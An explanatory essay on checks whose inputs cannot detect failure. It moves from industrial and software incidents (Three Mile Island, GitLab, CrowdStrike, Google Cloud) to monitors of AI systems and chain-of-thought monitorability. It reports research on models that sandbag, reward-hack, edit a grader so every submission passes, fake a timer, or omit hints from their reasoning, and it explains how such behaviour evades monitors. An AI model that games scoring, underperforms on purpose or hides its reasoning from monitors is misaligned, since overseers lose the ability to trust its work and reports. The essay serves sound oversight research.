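Unanimous agreement was somewhat informative. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. But independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together, and without the human labels nobody could have known whether the accuracy was 90.9% or 99.9%.

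Researchers don't fully know why judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge, and lists possible causes that its data can't separate, including similar training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters. Insufficient input can explain shared errors without any of these causes. If most runs that save a file are complete, every sensible judge that sees only the filename will pass them all, and they will all be wrong about the same incomplete runs.

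*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The two are regions on a continuum. Agreement between two runs of one judge on the same transcript is at the reliability end, and agreement among nine judges reading that transcript is close to it. Neither repeatability nor agreement between checks that share an input is evidence that a verdict is valid. Agreement between a transcript judge and a database check is better evidence, because a fault in one input needn't affect the other.

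People can share errors too. Dooskin showed 50 pairs of web pages to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests. They agreed fairly well on which page would win, with an average kappa of 0.53, but their kappa with the real winners was −0.03, no better than chance. The study comes from a company that sells such predictions and benefits from this finding, but professionals in an earlier public contest did about as badly. If the true outcome becomes known, as it does with an A/B test, an auditor can use it to check the human labels as well.

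## Gates in software delivery and operations

Benchmarks come with answer keys, and a team can pay people to label saved conversations. A gate in a running system must pass or fail a release or a backup before anyone knows the correct result, and the first evidence of that result may be an accident. Much of the evidence on how such gates fail therefore comes from accident reports, which show how a check failed but not how often similar checks do no harm.

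### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, rising pressure in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened a relief valve, as intended. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

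The operators saw the same light whether the valve was closed or stuck open. A sensor on the valve, or a measurement of the flow behind it, could have shown which it was.

The Commission found that the operators "did not heed other indications", but the control room made those indications harder to heed. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off-scale. An off-scale gauge has the same fault as the light, because it gives one reading for every value beyond its limit.

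A second misleading signal, the water level in the pressurizer (the tank below the relief valve), did even more damage. Operators watching it worried that the system was too full, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But with the valve open, the level can rise while the reactor loses water, as it had in 1977 at another plant, Davis-Besse, where the pressure fell at the same time. A rising level or falling pressure alone is ambiguous, but together they point to a leak. The Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

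An engineer can test whether an indicator light shows the state of a mechanism or only the command sent to it by disabling the mechanism on a test bench, sending the command and seeing whether the light changes. The same test works for software. If a deployment dashboard turns green while the target server is refusing all changes, the dashboard shows that the command was sent, not that the server was updated.

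### GitLab's backups

GitLab runs a service that stores software projects. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers tried to clear the standby copy of the main database and cleared the live one instead, losing about 300 GB. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the daily backup was no help:

1. A scheduled job on an application server was supposed to export the database and upload the result to cloud storage.
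2. That server held no database, so the software could not detect which version was in use and chose the export tool for PostgreSQL 9.2.
3. The live database ran version 9.6, so the tool stopped with an error.
4. The scheduler sent an email about the failure, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the required authentication.

When the engineers looked for the backups, the storage was empty. For anyone who relied on failure emails, a working backup and a broken one had looked the same. Other checks could have read much more:

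| What the check reads | What a pass establishes | Verdict on GitLab's backups |
|---|---|---|
| No failure email arrived | Nothing, unless such emails are known to get through | Pass |
| The scheduler started the job | The job started | Pass |
| The export ended without an error | The tool noticed no problem | Fail |
| A file is in storage | Something reached storage | Fail |
| The file is recent and of normal size | The export is probably whole | Fail |
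| A spare server loads the file and answers queries | The data could be restored on that day | Fail |

GitLab could have found its problem without the most laborious of these checks, just by looking for the backup file, but that was partly luck. In an incident note published before the full report, GitLab (2017) wrote that the backups seemed to produce files "only a few bytes in size". If that had been right, a check for the file's existence would have passed, and GitLab would have had to check its size to find the problem. A file of normal size may still be corrupt or lack a table, which only a restore is likely to reveal.

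GitLab recovered from a different copy. An automatic process copied the live database to a test environment every day, and an engineer happened to have made an extra copy about six hours before the accident. People used that environment, so they were in effect testing the copying process all the time. This did not fully test recovery, because the process deliberately removed webhooks, the settings that notify outside systems of events, and the engineers had to recover those separately. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the disks were slow. GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

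A restore drill tests the property directly:

1. Write a random value into the live database shortly before the backup runs.
2. Restore the backup to an empty server, without using anything that would be lost along with the original.
3. Look for the random value, compare the sizes of the main tables, and run the application on the restored data.
4. Record how long it took.

The random value distinguishes today's backup from an old one that restores equally well. The restore time matters because "we can restore the data" usually means within hours, and GitLab mentions another kind of snapshot that once took over a week to restore.

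Restore drills need a spare server, staff time and a second copy of sensitive data, which someone has to protect. A monthly drill can leave a broken backup unnoticed for a month, so the file's age and size are worth checking every day as well. GitLab had never tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. The remedies it listed include automated restore tests and a named owner.

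### CrowdStrike's wildcard

Some tests can't fail even when the defect they are meant to catch is present. The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, one of the company's regular updates to this software's detection rules crashed Windows machines around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which said that rules of a certain type could use 21 input values, and the installed software, which supplied only 20. For each value, a rule contains either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. When the 21st entry was a wildcard, the software did not need to read the missing value.

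Until that day, every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st place, including those in the 12 automated test cases and in the first several live releases. The stress test also used a rule that matched any value. The software supplied only 20 values, but it passed all of these, just as software that supplied all 21 would have. One of the new rules had a specific pattern in the 21st place, so the software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

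A pass was therefore no evidence about the number of values, no matter how many tests ran, just as passing the file gate is no evidence when every run saves a file. The tests still provided evidence about other things, such as whether the rules detected the attacks they described.

Another gate, the Content Validator, checked the new rules against the definition file before release. The file also specified 21 values, so the validator approved the rules. Its input didn't include the number of values the software actually supplied, so even a validator with flawless logic would have approved them. CrowdStrike nonetheless calls the approval a logic error.

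An auditor can find such gaps by breaking one field at a time in a working version and checking whether any test fails. This is mutation testing applied to a program's inputs. Every test would still have passed with the 21st value removed, and that result would have exposed the gap before a customer did. The company now requires tests with a specific pattern in every field.

Injected faults only help if they reach the code in question. Before release, the software had also been tested with fault injection and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd or random inputs. The certification tests used the rule files current at the time, all of which had the wildcard, so the tests presumably never made the software read the 21st value, however much they varied everything else.

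One of CrowdStrike's fixes is a check that counts the input values at build time. It only compares two numbers, but it would have caught a mismatch that the stress test and the certification both missed.

### Google's rollout without a trigger

CrowdStrike also began releasing new rules in stages, first to a few machines and then to more. This would probably have limited the damage in July 2024, because the new rules crashed a machine the next time a relevant event occurred. A staged rollout works less well if the fault appears only after something that hasn't happened yet.

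*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose checkout was affected, reproduces Google's report on such a case. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services against policies and quotas, and released the new version region by region. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy was present, and no region had one. Every stage of the rollout therefore passed without running the new code, and no problem appeared for two weeks.

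On 12 June, someone added a policy that triggered the new code and contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The code did not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide.

A rollout without the trigger is like a test with the wildcard, because sound and faulty versions both pass. The trigger may also be too rare to appear during a stage. If requests are independent and one in 10,000 contains the trigger, a stage that handles 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it, and a stage that handles 30,000 has a 5% chance. More traffic doesn't help if the trigger occurs only once, by an administrator's decision.

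The gate for each stage can therefore check how many times the new code ran as well as how many errors occurred. A stage with no errors in 40,000 runs has a result, but a stage where the code never ran should remain undecided. Google would also have needed a deliberate test, such as inserting a policy with blank fields in a test region, because a well-formed policy could have run the new code without crashing it.

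Google thinks a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on gradually, would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. That seems right only if staging also had a policy with blank fields, and the report doesn't explain where one would have come from. A more convincing remedy is Google's plan to spread changes to globally copied data in steps, with time to detect problems, so that the trigger goes through stages as the code did.

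The engineers had prepared a way to switch the new code off and finished doing so within 40 minutes, although one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. If a gate can't detect a fault in advance, a fast way to reverse the change limits the damage.

### When no result counts as success

During the same outage, some customers' monitoring failed because it also ran on Google Cloud. As at GitLab, these customers received no alarm, which is also what would have happened if nothing had been wrong.

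Software delivery tools sometimes record a missing result as a pass. On GitHub, a team can require certain jobs to succeed before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's documentation in 2025, a required job that is skipped because of a condition reports "Success" and doesn't block the merge. If a filter skips the entire workflow that contains the job, however, the required check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge.

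Teams commonly require only one final job, called "all checks passed", which depends on all the others. If a test job fails, GitHub by default skips the final job and counts it as a success, so the requirement is met despite the failure. A team can avoid this by making the final job run every time and check the results of the others.

Test runners differ in how they treat an empty run, for example after someone renames a folder and the runner no longer finds the tests:

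| Test runner | If it runs no tests |
|---|---|
| pytest (Python) | Returns an error code |
| unittest (Python), before version 3.12 | Reports success |
| unittest, from version 3.12 | Returns an error code |
| Go's test command, with a filter that matches nothing | Reports success, with a note that there were no tests to run |

pytest still reports success if it finds tests but skips every one of them. Defaults also change between versions, so it is safest to try the real setup. An auditor can open a change that deletes or skips all the tests and see whether the system would allow the merge.

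The general remedy is to list the results that a gate requires. Each result has to be present, belong to the version under review and cover a minimum number of tests. The minimum catches a run that finds only 3 of the usual 400 tests, which a check for empty results would miss. If any of these conditions isn't met, the gate records "no result", a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

Under this rule, a strict gate would block a documentation change even if it had no reason to run the tests. The team can add a job that reads the list of changed files and reports "not applicable", so that the exemption is based on evidence. Blocking whenever evidence is missing can also stop good work, as the gates in the tau2-bench experiment did when a shortened digest left out an order's status.

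Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still get through if one of the checks breaks. This is sensible for a quota, since a few customers exceeding their limits for an hour is much better than a worldwide outage. It would be dangerous for a check of whether the caller has permission to read the data. Deciding how to handle a request without a check result is therefore separate from deciding what to record, and a system can let the request through while still logging it as unchecked.

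### Gray failure

A health check can run on time, return a real result and still miss what users experience. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe this problem from incidents in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They define a gray failure as a situation in which at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy:

| | Application sees no problem | Application sees a problem |
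|---|---|---|
| **Observer sees no problem** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **Observer sees a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, and repair can start |

In one case at Azure, a driver fault cut virtual machines off from the network. Azure's management software monitored each machine by its heartbeat, a regular signal that the machine is running. The heartbeat travelled through a program on the same physical computer and never used the outside network, so it kept arriving. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained. The machine's own counters showed network traffic dropping soon after the fault began, but the management software didn't read them.

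In another case, a storage server was nearly full, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned new data. The manager kept sending data until the server crashed. The server restarted, looked healthy and received more data. When the system finally removed it, the load moved to other servers, some of which also crashed. The wrong result caused further failures because the system acted on it automatically.

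Huang and colleagues distinguish faults missed because the observer works poorly from faults that no single component has enough information to detect. Fixing the observer solves only the first problem. For the second, the researchers recommend combining reports from many components. Azure's engineers located overloaded storage and restarting network switches by collecting data on disk failures from many virtual machines and mapping the failures onto the network.

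Their definition of gray failure depends on what applications observe, and an application can be wrong. Taken literally, the definition would include cases where a customer's own software is misconfigured. A complaint is therefore a reason to investigate, but isn't enough by itself to label a problem as gray failure. They also write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, which is a judgment from experience rather than a count. The problem has lasted, and Li and Huang (2024) again presented cases from Azure in a conference talk with the same title, *Gray Failure*.

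### Probes that follow a user's path

The usual remedy is a probe that does what a user does. For an online shop, it might log in to a test account from outside the company's network, place an order, confirm that the order is stored and cancel it. An engineer can test the probe by breaking one step at a time, such as payment, and checking that the probe raises an alarm while the heartbeat continues.

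A probe can follow the right path and still be too small. Data centres connect their servers through several interchangeable core switches, and a switch may silently drop some packets without appearing to be down. If there are n core switches and a user's request fans out to m servers, the chance that it passes through one particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If one of 4 switches is faulty, a probe that contacts one server passes through it 25% of the time, while a real request that contacts 100 servers almost always does. Adding switches hardly helps. With 16, the real request still passes through the faulty switch 99.8% of the time, and four times as many switches could develop the fault. The faulty switch may drop only a few packets, which makes a single probe even less likely to detect the fault.

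Intermittent faults also take time to detect. If 2% of orders fail, a probe has to run about 150 times to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one failure. At one probe a minute, that takes two and a half hours. A busy shop's error logs would reveal the problem much sooner, as long as failed orders are logged.

Probes create test orders that someone has to keep out of the accounts, and they break when the site changes. They also cover only the paths someone thought to write down. Huang and colleagues warn that frequent probing can burden a system that is already struggling, and that a cloud provider can't imitate all the ways customers use its system.

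### Where a cheap check is enough

These drawbacks are a good reason to keep simple checks for the jobs they can do. A heartbeat is suitable for deciding whether to restart a program that has stopped, and replacing it with a more thorough check can do harm. If every server in a group reports itself unhealthy whenever it can't reach a shared database, and the system removes unhealthy servers, a brief database fault will take all of them out of service at once, even for pages that don't need the database. It is probably better to let the heartbeat control restarts and have the user-path probe alert a person.

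A display's label should match what the check reads. At Three Mile Island, a light labelled "close signal sent" would have been accurate and could still have helped an engineer find a fault in the control circuit. A backup dashboard can show "uploaded 02:10, 310 GB, last restored 9 days ago" instead of a green "Backups OK", so readers can see that nobody has restored last night's file.

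## Monitors of AI systems: actions, written reasoning and internal activity

People who monitor AI systems often want to know something harder to observe than whether an order went through in an online shop, such as whether a model failed a task on purpose. A monitor can read a model's final answer, an agent's actions and their results, the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), or a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text).

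### What each input can show

Suppose a company forbids an AI agent to open customers' files and wants to know whether the agent would obey even if it were sure that nobody would check. As long as the agent thinks someone may be watching, the log of its actions will be the same whether it would obey anyway or obeys only because it expects a check. The log can still show whether the agent has opened a file so far, which may be all the company needs.

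| Input | A property it can reveal | Two cases it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer is wrong | A model worked out the right answer, or copied it from a leaked key |
| Actions and tool results | The agent edited the program that scores it | An agent obeys a rule because it accepts it, or because it expects a check |
| Written reasoning | The model planned to fail, if it wrote the plan down | A model ignored a hint, or used it without mentioning it |
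| Activations | The model represents two inputs differently, such as a test and real use | The context is the same, but a fact that the model hasn't seen differs |

An input later in the table can contain information that an earlier one omits. In the coding session Zhang describes, an agent deleted one of a set of tests, then announced that it had converted the set. Its reasoning just before the announcement mentioned the deletion.

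However, "the reasoning" can mean either the raw text or the summary that some providers release in its place. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the two and criticizes papers for drawing conclusions from them as if they were interchangeable. If the raw text mentions a leaked answer and the summary omits it, a monitor that reads only the summary cannot find the mention. An auditor's list of fields should therefore record which version the monitor gets.

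Activations hold far more information than any text, but a monitor usually reads them through a probe, a small classifier that picks out one property. Mahran shows that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. If the readings are the same, the probe may have discarded the difference. A model also needn't act on every difference it represents, so even if a probe detects "this is a test", the model may not behave differently in tests.

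### How much the written reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and are of three types:

| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing, for example by adding a hint | That the change affected the model's behaviour |
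| Process | Choose problems with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Choose tasks where they can measure the property, such as cheating on a coding task | That the output has the property |

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with a model's reasoning than with its actions and answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it could read the reasoning, which makes sense if the reasoning contains evidence that the actions lack. But the reasoning was a poor guide in one test of sycophancy, and OpenAI warns that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour outside such tests. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which used a different kind of test, also found that monitors caught more when they could read GPT-5's reasoning.

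OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped the monitor, but less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. The reply, like an agent's final report, is a claim by the system being checked.

How much the reasoning adds depends on what the monitor already has. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines this uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. If a model follows a hint 90% of the time, a monitor that reads only the prompt can be right 90% of the time by always answering "yes", so the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which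 how much the reasoning helped predict whether an answer was correct varied a lot with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader saw the prompt.

OpenAI's main score, g-mean², does not reward such a constant answer. Its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor with shares of 80% and 95% scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

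For interventions, the researchers also need to know which cases are positive. Suppose a model picks option B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 15 of 30 runs with it. The hint raised the rate from 20% to 50%, so it accounts for about 9 of the 15 B answers in the hinted runs. The model would probably have given the rest anyway, and a monitor that finds no sign that the hint caused them hasn't missed anything.

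If the hint has no real effect, chance alone will make the rate look higher in about half of the problems, and the evaluation will penalise the monitor for missing an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues corrected this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's study. They split the 30 runs of each kind into 18 and 12. They keep a problem only if the effect is clearly positive in the larger part, and compute the score from the smaller part, so chance differences that helped a problem get selected can't also inflate its score.

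The correction changed one of the original findings, from a test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Late in a training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little sandbagging to detect, and the original method made this look like a fall in monitorability. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 on, too few to report a score. The release also included most of the evaluation datasets, so other developers can run the same tests.

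### When the reasoning leaves out a cause

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often models mention a hint that they have followed. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint:

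| Where the hint came up | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases. For a monitor that reads only the reasoning, the figure would be 12%, and reading the answers as well would barely lower it.

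GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its reasoning but not its answer in only 19.6% of cases. A monitor of final answers that works on one model could therefore fail badly on another.

The 12% figure is rough. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which also appear in ordinary reasoning, and they miss hints that the model paraphrases. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. Keyword matching found the professor mentioned somewhere in 97.6% of the cases where a model followed the professor's opinion. In an earlier study of the same responses, an LLM judge found the reasoning faithful in only 53.9% of cases with this kind of hint.

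Young also did not compare these results with runs without the hint, so some models may have picked the same wrong answer anyway. Young counted only responses that followed the hint, so the study gives no false alarm rate. A model that mentions the professor's opinion to reject it would match the same keywords.

Even reasoning that mentions everything relevant may not describe how the model got its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers cut models off partway through their reasoning. The answer stayed right or improved more often when they cut at steps that seemed to come after the model had settled on its answer than at comparable other steps. The answer apparently didn't depend on much of the later text. A monitor that uses the text to determine when the model reached its answer can therefore get the timing wrong, even if every sentence is true.

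Written reasoning may be a better guide when a model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes needing to write reasoning out from merely tending to, and notes that the usual evaluations don't separate the two. But a model that needs to write its reasoning out may still write down a wrong derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems, although nothing in the experiment gave the models a reason to hide anything.

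Guan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a monitor can fail to learn something from the reasoning. The information may be missing, or it may be in a form the monitor can't understand. Only missing information makes the input insufficient in the strict sense, since a better monitor could understand obscure wording. They also point out that missing information doesn't always matter. If a model skips the step "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, any monitor that knows the fact can fill it in. But a monitor can't use general knowledge to work out whether the model used a leaked answer.

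### Changing what the model writes

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that if models don't disclose what influenced them, developers have to make the reasoning more informative as well as improve the monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reasoning more informative by rewarding models when it carried information about the output beyond what the prompt gives, measured as conditional mutual information.

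The calculation compares several chains of thought for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four of them and then produces a certain piece of code after the first. If that code had a 90% probability after the first chain and 10% after each of the others, its average probability is 30%, and the first chain carries log₂(0.9/0.3) = 1.6 bits about it. If the code was equally likely after all four, the chain carries nothing about it. (The actual reward also divides by the length of the output.)

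One experiment began with a model whose earlier training had left it writing reasoning that concealed when its code was faulty. A fixed monitor that read only the reasoning had to flag code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones:

| Version of the model | Faulty code flagged | Other code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained for informative reasoning | 54.5% | 20.1% |
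| The same, with a limit on how far outputs can shift for a given chain of thought | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor never changed, so its poor initial result came from what the model gave it to read. Rewarding longer reasoning raised the share of faulty code flagged to only 3.9%, so the extra text alone explains little. The two trained versions have almost the same gap between their rates (34.4 and 33.5 percentage points), but the version with the limit is much more useful when faulty code is rare.

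The model's behaviour may have changed too. Anwar and colleagues note that training can make a model reveal its strategy or replace it with one that is easier to read. The version with the limit also wrote correct code more often than the others, so the set of faulty cases changed as well as their visibility.

In another experiment, they trained a model to shorten its reasoning, then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. An LLM judge scored monitorability by rating whether the reasoning was clear and contained every step needed to reach the answer. That input isn't enough to detect an influence the reasoning omits, because a complete, valid derivation gets full marks whether the model relied on it or chose the answer because of a hint and wrote the derivation afterwards.

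The training objective has a similar limit. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" carries much information about the output but none about why the model chose B. The objective should help most with properties one could infer from the prompt and output together, such as whether code cheats. However, Anwar and colleagues report that the gains came with more faithful reasoning, so the limit may matter less in practice.

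### AI auditors of agent logs

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) tests monitors on agents' logs from software and research tasks. It has 10,919 logs from 21 models, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The logs include examples of sandbagging and of reward hacking, where an agent exploits the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign logs.

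METR then hid the agents' reasoning from the monitor, which made little difference to detecting reward hacking but noticeably harmed the detection of sandbagging. An agent usually has to act to game its score, and the log includes the code it writes, whereas one that fails on purpose may do nothing that an honest, less able agent wouldn't do. The reward hacking result is less certain than the sandbagging result because METR had few examples of reward hacking with visible reasoning.

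An agent tasked with making a program faster replaced the clock with one that reported a thousandth of the elapsed time, and described this in a comment as a performance trick. One monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and reported no manipulation of the timers. Its input included the line of code that replaced the clock, so a more careful monitor could have caught the manipulation from the same input.

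Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with five models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. At the same false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news summary of what appears to be this study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. METR's best monitors, which included GPT-5, had reached 87% on the same collection, so the result seems to depend on details such as which logs a team includes.

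OpenAI's o3 was one of the agents that every auditor caught, and its log contained very strong evidence. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

The sandbagging result is weaker evidence about real use. METR found no severe cases that had arisen naturally, so it instructed a model to sabotage tasks and edited the instructions out of its reasoning. In the published examples, the edited reasoning still includes statements like "I want to sabotage this task", which gives a monitor evidence that a real saboteur might never write down. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, because a capable model could imitate a weaker one. Human auditors also had trouble with such cases in *Auditors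 Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), even though they had the full logs and an AI-written audit report.

Even when the evidence is in the log, false alarms limit what an auditor can do. Suppose 2% of 100,000 logs contain reward hacking, and an auditor catches 98% of those while flagging 5% of the clean logs. It flags 1,960 real cases and 4,900 clean ones, so 29% of its flags are correct. If only one log in 1,000 contained reward hacking, 2% of its flags would be correct. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of flags correct.

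Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. An estimate doesn't require anyone to know which flags are right:

share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, the auditor flags 6.86% of the logs, and (6.86 − 5)/(98 − 5) gives 2%. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were actually 6% and the team assumed 5%, the formula would give about 3%. Teams need to measure false alarms on their own logs because a rate from a benchmark may not be close enough.

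### When a second monitor helps

The difference that hiding the reasoning made in METR's test fits a general result. Mahran proves that adding a monitor increases what a group of monitors can distinguish if and only if the new monitor separates a pair of cases that the others all merge. Here are six ways a run might end, with what two simple monitors register about each:

| What happened | Monitor of actions | Monitor of reasoning |
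|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Normal run, passed | No bad plan |
| Edited the scorer and wrote about it | Edited scorer | Bad plan |
| Edited the scorer silently | Edited scorer | No bad plan |
| Honest failure | Normal run, failed | No bad plan |
| Failed on purpose and wrote about it | Normal run, failed | Bad plan |
| Failed on purpose silently | Normal run, failed | No bad plan |

The monitor of actions catches both kinds of edited scorer but cannot tell the three failures apart. Adding the monitor of reasoning separates the failure with a written plan from the other two. A third monitor that reads only whether the run passed would add nothing, because the monitor of actions already records that. Honest failure and silent sandbagging would still look the same, even with more monitors of actions and written reasoning. METR suggests comparing a model's results across tasks, since a model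 that fails an easy task after solving harder ones of the same kind deserves a closer look.

Mahran's criterion covers every distinction, including ones that don't affect the verdict. Suppose a new monitor could only tell whether an agent that edited the scorer had written about the edit. It would add discrimination in Mahran's sense, but the agent already fails the check in both cases. To improve a particular check, a new monitor has to separate two cases that deserve different verdicts.

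The theory also assumes that each monitor makes full use of the information it receives. Real monitors often don't, so a second model reading the same log might still have detected the altered clock.

Mahran extends the argument to a model that controls one of the inputs, as it partly controls its own reasoning. In the table, a model that sandbags could leave its plan out of the reasoning and look like an honest failure, because only the reasoning distinguishes the two. A model that edited the scorer couldn't pass that off as honest work this way, because the log of actions would show the edit. This holds if the evaluator compares the inputs with each other, the model can't alter the log, and changing the reasoning doesn't change anything else. The last condition often fails for language models, since a model that writes different reasoning may also reach a different answer.

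### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Safety claims are often about what a model can't do, such as find serious security flaws in code. Mahran's other main result is that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can show that it lacks one only if the model cooperates.

If a model replies differently to two inputs, and the difference isn't due to chance, it must have told them apart. But identical replies don't show that it failed to, because it may have detected the difference and hidden this. Suppose an evaluator shows a model 200 pairs of programs, one safe and one flawed in each pair, and it answers "no flaw" every time. The evaluator can't tell from these answers whether the model missed the flaws or detected them all and hid this. Another 2,000 pairs wouldn't help, because the model could keep giving the same answer in either case.

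The agent that leaves customers' files alone is in the same position. The company could run it with and without a notice that a monitor is active. If the agent reliably opens the files only when there is no notice, the company learns that it distinguishes the two situations and that its obedience depends on the check. If the agent never opens them, it may accept the rule or suspect that someone is watching even without the notice.

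"Cooperation" has a narrow meaning here. A cooperative model shows a distinction whenever it can. If the evaluator can assume this, a failure does show that the model lacks the distinction. The impossibility result rests on other assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The evaluator reads only behaviour | A probe of the activations may reveal the distinction, but a probe that finds nothing usually can't rule it out |
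| The model stays the same during the tests | Further training, or noise added to its weights, may bring the ability out |
| The model can imitate a weaker one exactly | The evaluator may notice the differences, if it knows how a weaker model would really behave |
| The model carries no memory from one question to the next | The theory doesn't cover this case |

Some of these failures help the evaluator. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which models received a system instruction to underperform. Adding noise to the weights significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. A model that is simply weak has no hidden ability for the noise to uncover. Imitating a weaker model may also be hard. The theory shows that a sufficiently discerning model could do it perfectly, but not that any current model can compute such an imitation or would try.

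So poor test results are still evidence of weakness, but anyone who uses them in a safety case to argue that a model lacks an ability has to explain why they believe the model was trying. They can also state the narrower fact the evidence supports, for instance that the model found none of the 200 flaws with these prompts, even after training on similar examples.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) were similarly careful in wording their claim in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. The researchers conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. The experiment doesn't test whether the audit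 would detect a model that concealed its aims.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A person who rates an agent's work is also a check whose input can be incomplete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards what its raters prefer, so gaps in what the raters see affect what the model learns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this theoretically for raters who see only part of each run. In the paper's model, a rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the run that seems better on average under that belief. Training then favours runs that look good to the rater, whether or not they are good.

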